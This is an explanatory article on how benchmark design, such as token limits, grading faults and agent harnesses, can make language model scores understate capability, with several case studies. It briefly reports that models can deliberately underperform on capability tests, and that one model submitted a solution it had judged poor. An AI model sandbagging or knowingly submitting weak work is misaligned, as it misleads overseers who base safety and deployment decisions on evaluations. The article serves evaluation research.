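# How benchmark design can underestimate what language models can do

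## What a benchmark score measures and how it can come out too low

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare language models and track their progress, usually reporting the result as one number, such as the percentage of questions a model got right. That number depends on both the model and the software that runs the test. For example, the software for SecEval, a benchmark of 2,189 multiple-choice questions about computer security, caps each answer at five tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. The service hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepts no cap below 16, so it rejected every request, and the SecEval software graded the error messages as answers. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues raised the cap to 16, and the score rose from 0.3% to 81.4% (*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*,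 2026).

The low score in that case was an underestimate because it was below the capability that readers would take it to measure, and the same cause would lower the score every time someone repeated the test. Most underestimates are harder to spot. Readers would suspect an error if a leading model scored 0.3%, but a score of 60% that should be 80% looks plausible. There is also no settled routine yet for catching such errors. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

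### Capability and performance

A benchmark score is too low when it understates a model's capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". (The quotation marks are theirs, and the definition leaves open whether a model has intentions.) In plainer terms, a capability is what a model can do under stated conditions that give it a fair chance. Performance is what the model did in one test run, and a score summarizes that performance.

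Their example is a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room, or with someone distracting him, Kevin will get vases wrong even though he still has the skill. Similarly, changing the wording of the instructions, how the software samples the model's next word, or even how it splits text into tokens can raise or lower a language model's performance considerably without changing the model itself.

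Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning work with roughly this notion of ability: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions. Reliable success under one set of conditions is then enough to show that the model can do the task. To show that it can't, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable set of conditions, and a failed test rules out only one.

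The two philosophers think the working notion should also require that a success come from doing the task. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 plus 34 correctly without doing any addition. Memorised answers and luck raise the same problem.

Psychologists have long distinguished performance from competence, recognizing that a test result can overstate or understate what someone can do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who does well by cheating and a competent student who does badly because they freeze in the exam. It observes that people who study language models use the distinction almost exclusively to discount successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the case of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording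 of the question.

Taken too far, this reasoning would make it impossible to show that a model cannot do something, since someone could always propose one more prompt. Testers can address this by looking for a pattern of failures and stating the test conditions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, and diagnoses a weakness only when it shows up consistently across similar items. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a claim that omits how the testers drew out the model's abilities as a claim about a testing configuration. Others can check a claim that states its conditions, such as "This model fails at task X with this prompt, these tools and this much room to answer."

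### From tasks to score

Berriche and colleagues write the whole procedure as a formula, in which S(m) is the score of model m:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. Each letter stands for a stage that works on the output of the stage before it. A school geography exam has the same stages and can go wrong in the same ways.

- D is the dataset: the questions and the answer key. If the teacher's key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, every pupil who writes Canberra loses a mark.
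- P is the prompt, meaning the instructions and layout that surround each question. On the exam this is the cover sheet. If it tells pupils to tick one box and some questions have two right answers, the obedient pupils lose marks.
- I is inference, the actual running of the model, with settings for how long an answer may be, how much randomness goes into it and what makes it stop. The equivalent is a bell that rings after ten minutes of an hour-long paper.
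- E is extraction and scoring. An extractor picks the final answer out of the model's text and a grader compares it with the key. A scanning machine that cannot read blue ink fails at this stage.
- A is aggregation, the rule that turns many marks into one number. If a school reports only the share of pupils with a perfect paper, a class in which everyone got nine questions out of ten right scores zero.

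Because the stages are nested, correct answers lost at an early stage are hard to recover later. For example, a grader can't give credit for an answer that the time limit cut off. Small losses also compound. If a model could answer every question, but each of three stages lost a tenth of the correct answers that reached it, the score would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, even though no single stage would look badly broken.

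### Error that averages out and error that does not

Every test has some noise. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error, φ = θ + ε, and assumes that the error averages zero. If that assumption holds, more testing reduces the noise in the average score.

Adding questions to a benchmark makes its score more precise, but it doesn't correct a score that is too low because right answers are marked wrong. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the extractor, the program that picks the final answer out of each response, misses a quarter of those correct answers, the expected score is 60%. On 100 questions the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so one run might give 56% and the next 63%. On 10,000 questions it is about half a point, so the score will be very close to 60% every time,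 still about 20 points too low. Much of the statistical work on benchmarks concerns random variation in scores. NIST, for instance, has tried statistical models that quantify this uncertainty more precisely, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Such work helps determine whether a two-point lead means anything, but it doesn't correct for the answers the extractor misses.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, add the missing terms to the equation. The observed result on a question becomes the true score plus terms for the question's phrasing, the model's settings and the surrounding context, plus random error. They measured the phrasing term by comparing each model's score on the original wording with its average over many rewordings of the same questions. Across seven small open models and eight tasks, they found systematic differences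 of up to 15 percentage points in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations.

The differences went in both directions, with no clear pattern across models, so wording alone is no reason to expect scores to be too low. Mechanical faults that delete or garble an answer are more likely to lower scores than raise them, because they can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one but rarely do the reverse.

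Jo and Wilson also prove that bias cannot be detected from the results alone. If any amount is added to the true score and subtracted from the phrasing term, the predicted results on the original questions stay the same. To separate the two, someone has to change the procedure and see how the results change.

### An audit of eight benchmarks

In the spring of 2026, Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models with downloadable weights and four models that developers had specialised for security work. For each benchmark, the researchers reconstructed both the pipeline described in the documentation and the one carried out by the published code. For 44 of the 72 settings they checked, the documentation either omitted the setting or contradicted the code, so two careful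 teams could follow the same paper and run different tests.

They looked for failure modes, their term for recurring features of a procedure that can change a score without any change in the model's capability. They found 15, spread across all five stages, and every benchmark had at least two.

The team could measure some effects more firmly than others, depending on where in the pipeline they occurred. For faults in extraction, scoring or aggregation, they could usually re-score the model's stored outputs under a different rule and compare the results. Because the outputs are identical, the whole difference comes from the rule. A change to the prompt or the length limit requires new outputs. This re-generation makes the comparison less clean because the new text may differ in other ways too, and the team did not estimate how much scores vary from one run to the next. In a few cases they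 could do neither, so they estimated the effect from the gap between the affected model and the median of its unaffected peers. This is their weakest evidence, since a model may also score below its peers because it is less capable.

Finally, they ran everything again through one standard pipeline, without changing the questions or the answer keys. The average score of the ten models rose on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.3 percentage points (CTI-Bench) and 32.9 (CyberMetric). The faults had affected some models much more than others, so a benchmark that works well for the model its designers had in mind can still fail for another. On CyberMetric, the lowest of the ten scores rose from 1.0% to 85.2%, while the highest changed only from 96.8% to 96.2%.

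Not all of that rise should be read as capability that the old tests had missed. The standard pipeline uses a language model as its grader, which accepts correct answers in unexpected formats. People who think that following the format is part of the task will object, though the team found that none of the eight benchmarks set out to test this. The team also lists four of its own choices on which reasonable people could differ. Some of the faults had also pushed scores up, for instance where a benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total. The audit covers only one field, and the team thinks that the mechanical faults may well occur in others but did not test this.

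### Why the direction of the error matters

For a company buying a model to do its accounts, a score that is too high is the greater risk. For safety decisions, a score that is too low is usually worse, because underestimating a dangerous ability leads to missing safeguards, while overestimating it leads to unnecessary ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that the company uses capability measurements in its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

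Such an argument often rests on a finding that the model cannot do something, and tests support that kind of finding least well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that performance on dangerous tasks depends so much on the examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do those tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, since an outsider with better software or more computing power may get more out of it.

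A preliminary score that is too low can also keep a developer from testing further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework in which one company promises in-depth evaluations if preliminary ones "cannot rule out" proficiency in hazardous capabilities. The extra effort to "avoid underestimating model capabilities" comes in the in-depth round, so if the preliminary score is too low, the company may never make that effort. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use methods that minimise under-elicitation, the failure to bring out a model's best performance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

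Scores that are too low also distort forecasts of what later models will do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists such forecasting as one of the standard purposes of capability evaluation. Forecasters work from the trend in scores, which can be steep. OpenAI reports that the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a test lowers every model's score by the same proportion, a forecaster who extends the trend will expect each milestone too late. A fault that affects only newer models is more confusing, because scores level off while the models keep improving, then jump when someone fixes the test software.

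*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that models can also deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities, but this cause of low scores is separate from test design.

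## Limits on tokens and time

To make sure each test run ends, the software that runs a model sets a token budget, the most text the model may produce for one task. When the model reaches the budget, the software stops it, even in mid-sentence. The extractor then looks for a final answer in the text produced so far. If the model was two lines away from writing the correct answer, "18", the extractor finds nothing or picks up another number from the working, and the grader marks the problem wrong.

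Tight token or time limits made sense when the expected answer was a label or a single letter. They lower scores most for models that work through a problem in writing, because these models give the answer last and can run out of tokens or time before reaching it.

### A sweep from 8 tokens to 4,096

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of the token budget by varying it while keeping the model, prompts and scoring rule the same. The study tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems. The truncation rate is the share of responses cut off because they reached the budget.

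| Token budget | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With 8 tokens the model looks incapable of arithmetic that it gets right 93% of the time when it has room to finish. With 256 it looks merely mediocre, and only the truncation rate beside the score reveals the problem. (Some responses had already stated the right answer when the software cut them off. At 256 tokens only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% earned credit.)

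Token limits affect reasoning models more, because these models write out long working, often hidden from the user, before they begin the answer, and the limit usually has to cover both. In a separate run, Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and left none for the answer. The software truncated every response, and accuracy was 8.4%, 43 percentage points below the run without reasoning at the same limit. Verma warns that the two runs are not a fair comparison, since they left very different amounts of room for the answer.

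Leaving the reasoning mode off can also lower a score, because the model can't work through the problem before answering. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked directly, solved 0.3% of the puzzles without extended reasoning and 27.3% with it.

Raising the token limit stops improving accuracy at some point. When Verma extended the sweep to 4,096 tokens, accuracy was 93.25% at both 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven of the 1,319 answers, none from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The average response grew only from 290 tokens to 293, because most responses ended by themselves long before the limit. A high limit therefore adds little computation on a test like this, although Verma did not measure how long the rare runaway responses became.

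The token budget at which accuracy stops rising depends on the model, the task and the reasoning mode, so testers have to find it by trial. Verma recommends raising the budget on a separate sample of problems until almost no answers are cut off and accuracy has stopped rising. On some tasks, more reasoning doesn't help even when the budget allows it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests of whether models can infer what other people believe and want, and that long reasoning hurt performance on more complex problems of this kind.

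### A five-token limit and a newline

The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues contains two failures that look like truncation at first. In one, the SecEval case, the hosting service rejected GPT-5.4's requests because of their five-token budget. Five tokens would have been enough for a multiple-choice letter, but the model never ran. Its 0.3% score came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the answer key. GPT-5.4 was the only one of the ten models in the audit that was affected.

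The other failure involved a stop rule, an instruction to end the response as soon as certain text appears. RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 security questions, ended responses at the first newline. This keeps a model that answers on the first line from continuing past its answer. Qwen3.6, however, begins with reasoning that contains a newline, so the software stopped it before it had written an answer, and the grader received empty responses. Berriche and colleagues let the model end the response itself, gave it enough tokens to complete its reasoning, and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer. The score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

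Measuring the truncation rate would not have revealed either fault, because no response reached its token budget. To find such faults, evaluators have to check why each response ended or read a few of the responses.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about output limits began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models. They chose four puzzles because they could raise the difficulty gradually and the models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training.

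- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
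- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models had up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and the team collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size.

Accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. On Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Two other findings suggested a more fundamental problem than length. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token budget left. The collapse also came at about the same puzzle size when the prompt contained the solution algorithm and the model only had to carry it out. The team concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities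 beyond a certain complexity.

#### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. The simplest objection was that the Apple team had tested River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A model that recognised this would still have scored zero.

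Lawsen's main objection was that the longer solutions exceed the token budget. At roughly 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the budget of 64,000, but the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000. An earlier version of the comment had put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have matched the collapse almost perfectly. But that limit was based on models writing out the whole list again at every step, and readers pointed out that they don't.

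In the corrected comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit but suggests that the models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen doesn't say how often this happened. The Apple team had also kept only answers in the requested format, which should have excluded at least some that described the pattern without listing the moves.

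Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves and would take well over 300,000 tokens to write out. The models produced correct programs with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. A smaller objection was that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution while the grader accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the prompt was working on a much harder problem than the grader required.

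#### Apple's reply

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but stood by the rest of their results. They reported that with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255. By Lawsen's estimate, that is about 400 tokens into the list of moves, far below the token limit. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed once there were three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

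Some critics had suggested that because models choose each token partly at random, they were bound to make a mistake somewhere in a long list. The team removed that randomness for DeepSeek-R1, and the model's performance collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than before. They also supplied the algorithm for Checker Jumping, which is less familiar than Tower of Hanoi, and again saw no meaningful improvement.

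They rejected Lawsen's program test because programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one would reveal little about reasoning. They compared the test to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

#### Later replications

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each request started where the last had ended, so no single answer was long. Performance still broke down at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on, often because they moved disks back and forth without making progress. The researchers ran only ten trials per puzzle size, and continuing a half-finished puzzle may be harder in some ways than starting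 a new one. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with output length being the main cause of failure.

The results for River Crossing were very different, and the size of a puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty. When tested only on solvable puzzles, the same model reliably moved 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. The hardest cases were four and five pairs in a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

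Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked why accuracy collapses when the model already has the algorithm. They gave two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1 an explicit rule for each move, labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would be useless, and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, as it had in Apple's study. Their explanation is that each step adds a small error to the model's internal calculation, and the output goes wrong once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. This leads to a formula for the accuracy a:

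a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways an error can push the output towards a wrong token, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. For q = 2 the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r were 0.0001, accuracy would be almost 100% at 30 moves, 63% at 100 and about 11% at 300. Errors build up steadily over this range, but accuracy falls sharply because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

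The formula fitted most of Raju and Netrapalli's data, which covered eight kinds of task and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked when the prompt forced the model to use one particular method. Raju and Netrapalli take this as a sign that the model had been using different methods for short and long numbers.

The argument has continued with newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine puzzles to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and again reported abrupt drops in performance, often of more than 50%. They reason that a model that truly carries out an algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to shallow pattern matching. But by their own arithmetic, a steady error rate also produces a sudden drop. They note that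 if each move is right with probability p, a solution of L moves succeeds with probability of about p to the power L. In Tower of Hanoi, L roughly doubles with every disk, so a model that gets 99% of moves right would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never.

#### What the objections explain

| Part of the reported collapse | Do the objections explain it? |
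|---|---|
| River Crossing, six or more pairs | Yes. With a three-person boat there is no solution. |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | Yes. The list of moves does not fit in 64,000 tokens. |
| Tower of Hanoi, about 8 to 12 disks | Mostly not. The list fits, the first errors come early, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at a similar size when it wrote a few moves at a time. |
| River Crossing with three to five pairs, and Checker Jumping | No. The puzzles are solvable and the failures begin with short solutions. |
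| Blocks World | Perhaps in part, because the prompt asked for more than the grader required. |

So the token budget accounts for much less of the collapse than the early critics thought. The models of 2025 did fail to write out a few hundred moves without a mistake. But for Tower of Hanoi, the critics have the better case that this was not a failure of reasoning. The models could write a program that solves the puzzle, and Raju and Netrapalli's results suggest that they made mistakes while carrying out a method they had in front of them. The low scores accurately reflected how the models handled long, exact work without tools, but understated how well they knew how to solve the puzzle. The failures on short River Crossing puzzles are harder to explain as something other than poor reasoning, at least for the models Apple tested.

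### Agents and very large budgets

An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its token budget covers the whole session, which may run to millions of tokens. If the budget runs out while the agent is still making progress, the task counts as failed.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that agents' success on its set of short hacking tasks rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance by about 25%.

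In its work on cyber tasks, AISI found that success grows roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so success keeps rising, but each further gain takes more tokens. A gain that takes 1 million extra tokens at a budget of 1 million takes 50 million extra at a budget of 50 million. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the curves precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

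Larger token budgets also improve results on longer attacks. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the attack needed no extra skill to get these gains, so a small budget is a poor basis for judging what an attacker could do.

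Performance on some tasks levels off early. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model reached its plateau within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code or trying out an attack. Without such feedback, the agent can learn little from another attempt.

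The Decoder reports that the time a human expert needs for a task predicts how many tokens an agent will use, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. A fixed token budget therefore puts a hidden limit on task length. Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a small fixed budget also understates the progress between model generations.

The extent to which a given budget limits models can change quickly, though. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Even with that limit, two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set. The tasks had become so easy for these models that the budget made little difference.

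### Timeouts and machine resources

A coding agent also needs a computer on which to install packages, compile programs and run tests, and the benchmark's operators decide how much memory, processing power and time it gets. If memory runs out for a moment, the system may kill the agent's program. If the machine is slow, a correct solution may still be compiling when the time limit expires. The grader records a failure in both cases.

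Anthropic measured this effect in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through the command line, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the machines with the fewest and the most resources. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01) and is larger than the usual gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

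ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes the study, in which Anthropic tried six set-ups, and separates two effects. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mainly prevented spurious failures, such as crashes unrelated to the quality of the agent's work. Beyond that, it let agents solve problems they could not solve before. Preventing spurious failures corrects an underestimate. The later gains are more debatable, because a bigger machine allows approaches that a smaller one would rule out, and someone has to decide which machine the test is about.

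A six-point difference is also close to the noise in a single run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that a score based on one attempt per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A comparison of two machines with one run each could easily miss the effect of resources or show one that isn't there, so separating that effect from noise requires repeated runs on each machine.

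Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the tasks needed, then chose limits that left the final results unchanged. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model and responses that exceed the output token limit.

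### When the limit is part of the test

There is a good case for tight budgets. A company that wants an agent to fix bugs cares what a fix costs and how long it takes, and an agent that succeeds after 100 million tokens may be useless to it. Limits also make comparisons fair. AISI gave both models 10 million tokens for the network attack, and GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. If the budgets had differed, part of that gap might have come from the extra tokens. Tight budgets also make testing cheaper. AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

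These are reasons to set a budget and publish it with the score, but they do not justify treating the score as the most a model can do. For cyber risk, AISI recommends always interpreting a result together with the computing budget behind it. A curve of success against budget is useful both to buyers who care about price and to officials who worry about well-funded attackers.

A hard limit can also be a poor way to measure how efficiently agents use tokens. Faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 made agents look wasteful. When Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired those tasks in *Benchmarks as Software*, they found that 28.8% of the tokens used in failed attempts on them had gone into work that passed once the task was fixed.

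Verma's arithmetic runs show the same problem on a small scale. Lowering the limit from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced Qwen3-8B's average use per problem by about a fifth, from 290 tokens to 235. But it also cut off so many nearly finished answers that the number of tokens used per correct answer rose from 311 to about 456.

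## The software around the model: tools, memory and instructions

A language model on its own can only produce text. It needs a harness (many researchers say "scaffold") to open a file or run a program. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model specifies, and keeps a record of what happened. Programmers use some harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for their daily work, while others, such as mini-SWE-agent, are deliberately minimal. The same model can score very differently depending on which harness it runs in.

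### How a harness works

Suppose the task is to run the code behind a scientific paper and report the accuracy it produces. The harness sends the model general instructions, a description of the tools it may use, and the task. The model replies with a request, such as a command to list the files. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between calls. This repeats, sometimes more than a hundred times, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, the harness has to shorten the conversation or end the run.

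Instructions written for everyday use can cause problems in a benchmark. Claude Code and Codex are designed mainly for work with a person who checks in occasionally, and a benchmark has no such person. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a note from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes GPT-5 ending its runs in Codex by offering further help to a user who did not exist. Claude Code also tells the model to keep a to-do list, and in one run Claude Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

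Tools that suit one model can hamper another. *kw-bench* (2026), which compared harnesses on office-style work, found that Claude Code opens PDF files as page images, which works for a model that reads images as well as Claude does but makes the task harder for others. Codex's tools for editing and searching files expect requests in a special format, and the model tested in Codex, which was not the one it normally uses, could not call them at all.

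Small technical differences can cause correct work to fail when the harness runs an action. mini-SWE-agent stops any command that takes longer than 30 seconds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 attempts that were counted as failures because the grader crashed. The agent had rebuilt a software component with one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and the grader used another.

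Harnesses also differ in how much tool output they return to the model. In the kw-bench runs, one small harness returned 277,000 characters over a run, while Claude Code returned 6.78 million, including more than 500,000 from a single PDF. The model has to reread all of this at every later step. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, reports the same problem with OpenHands, a harness that tends to load entire files. OpenHands fills the context window sooner and solves fewer tasks than harnesses that search for the relevant lines.

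Finally, the harness has to handle responses and conversations that grow too long. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested the model Qwen3.8-27B on 445 programming tasks. When a response hit the length cap, Claude Code asked the model to continue. OpenCode, an open-source harness, did not, and it lost 33 attempts as a result. Its overall score was 8 to 9 points below those of the other two harnesses in the study. Raising the cap on the affected tasks increased the number of successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which suggests that the cap was the cause, although the increase was not statistically significant. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the conversation, so 11 of its attempts on a set of 45 harder tasks overflowed the context window. This had a limited effect on its relative score because the other harnesses failed most of the same tasks.

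### The CORE-Bench case

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. Its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks. In each, the agent gets a paper's code and data and must install whatever the code needs, run it, and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, ran all models in one standard harness, CORE-Agent, so that their scores would be comparable.

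In November 2025 HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%, below the 51% of the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and got 78%. Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), written for the HAL team, gives the results for four models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
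| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be partly luck. The result for Opus 4.1 looks especially uncertain, because HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard also lists a score of 42% for the same model in the same CORE-Agent harness with reasoning effort set to high. But a difference of 16 tasks out of 45 is hard to attribute to chance. Claude Code also cut the cost of running Opus 4.5 from $169 to $87.

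#### The grading errors

Carlini also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. When the team built the benchmark, they ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to cover normal variation between runs. With three runs that range is

mean ± 4.97 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the code gives exactly the same number every time, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single point. An answer that differs in the last decimal place is then wrong. Other tasks had vague questions, and the grader rejected reasonable readings of them.

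The HAL team checked the answers by hand and marked Opus 4.5 correct on eight more tasks. They also removed one task that had become impossible because the paper's dataset was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95%, leaving two real failures, and Kapoor declared the benchmark solved.

Nobody caught these grading errors earlier because most agents never produced an answer that the grader could wrongly reject. When CORE-Bench came out, the best agents scored about 20%, and most of them got stuck installing old software. Stronger agents finished the tasks, often by a correct route that the designers had not thought of. Kapoor advises checking the last unsolved tasks of a benchmark by hand, since many of them are unsolved only because of faulty grading.

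The benchmark's flaws could raise scores as well as lower them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues examined the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts that let an agent find the answer without reproducing the paper. For example, one question asked for the label of the blue line in a chart, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colours.

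#### Why Claude Code did so much better

Kapoor was unsure why, but suggested two possibilities. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

Neither explanation fits the later results very well. Nadgir and colleagues repaired the benchmark, which now has 39 tasks, and tested newer models on it. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of only three tasks. Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92% in Claude Code. If detailed instructions hindered strong models in general, or if tuning had made Claude models dependent on Claude Code, Opus 4.6 should have done worse in CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent did have more time, though, with five hours per task compared with 45 minutes for the other harnesses. In one of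 its failures in Claude Code, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer when time ran out.

A different model now had the big gap between harnesses. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex, its maker's harness. It also scored 85% in OpenCode, at a higher reasoning setting, so its good results were not limited to Codex. Something about the combination of GPT-5.4 and CORE-Agent lowered its score.

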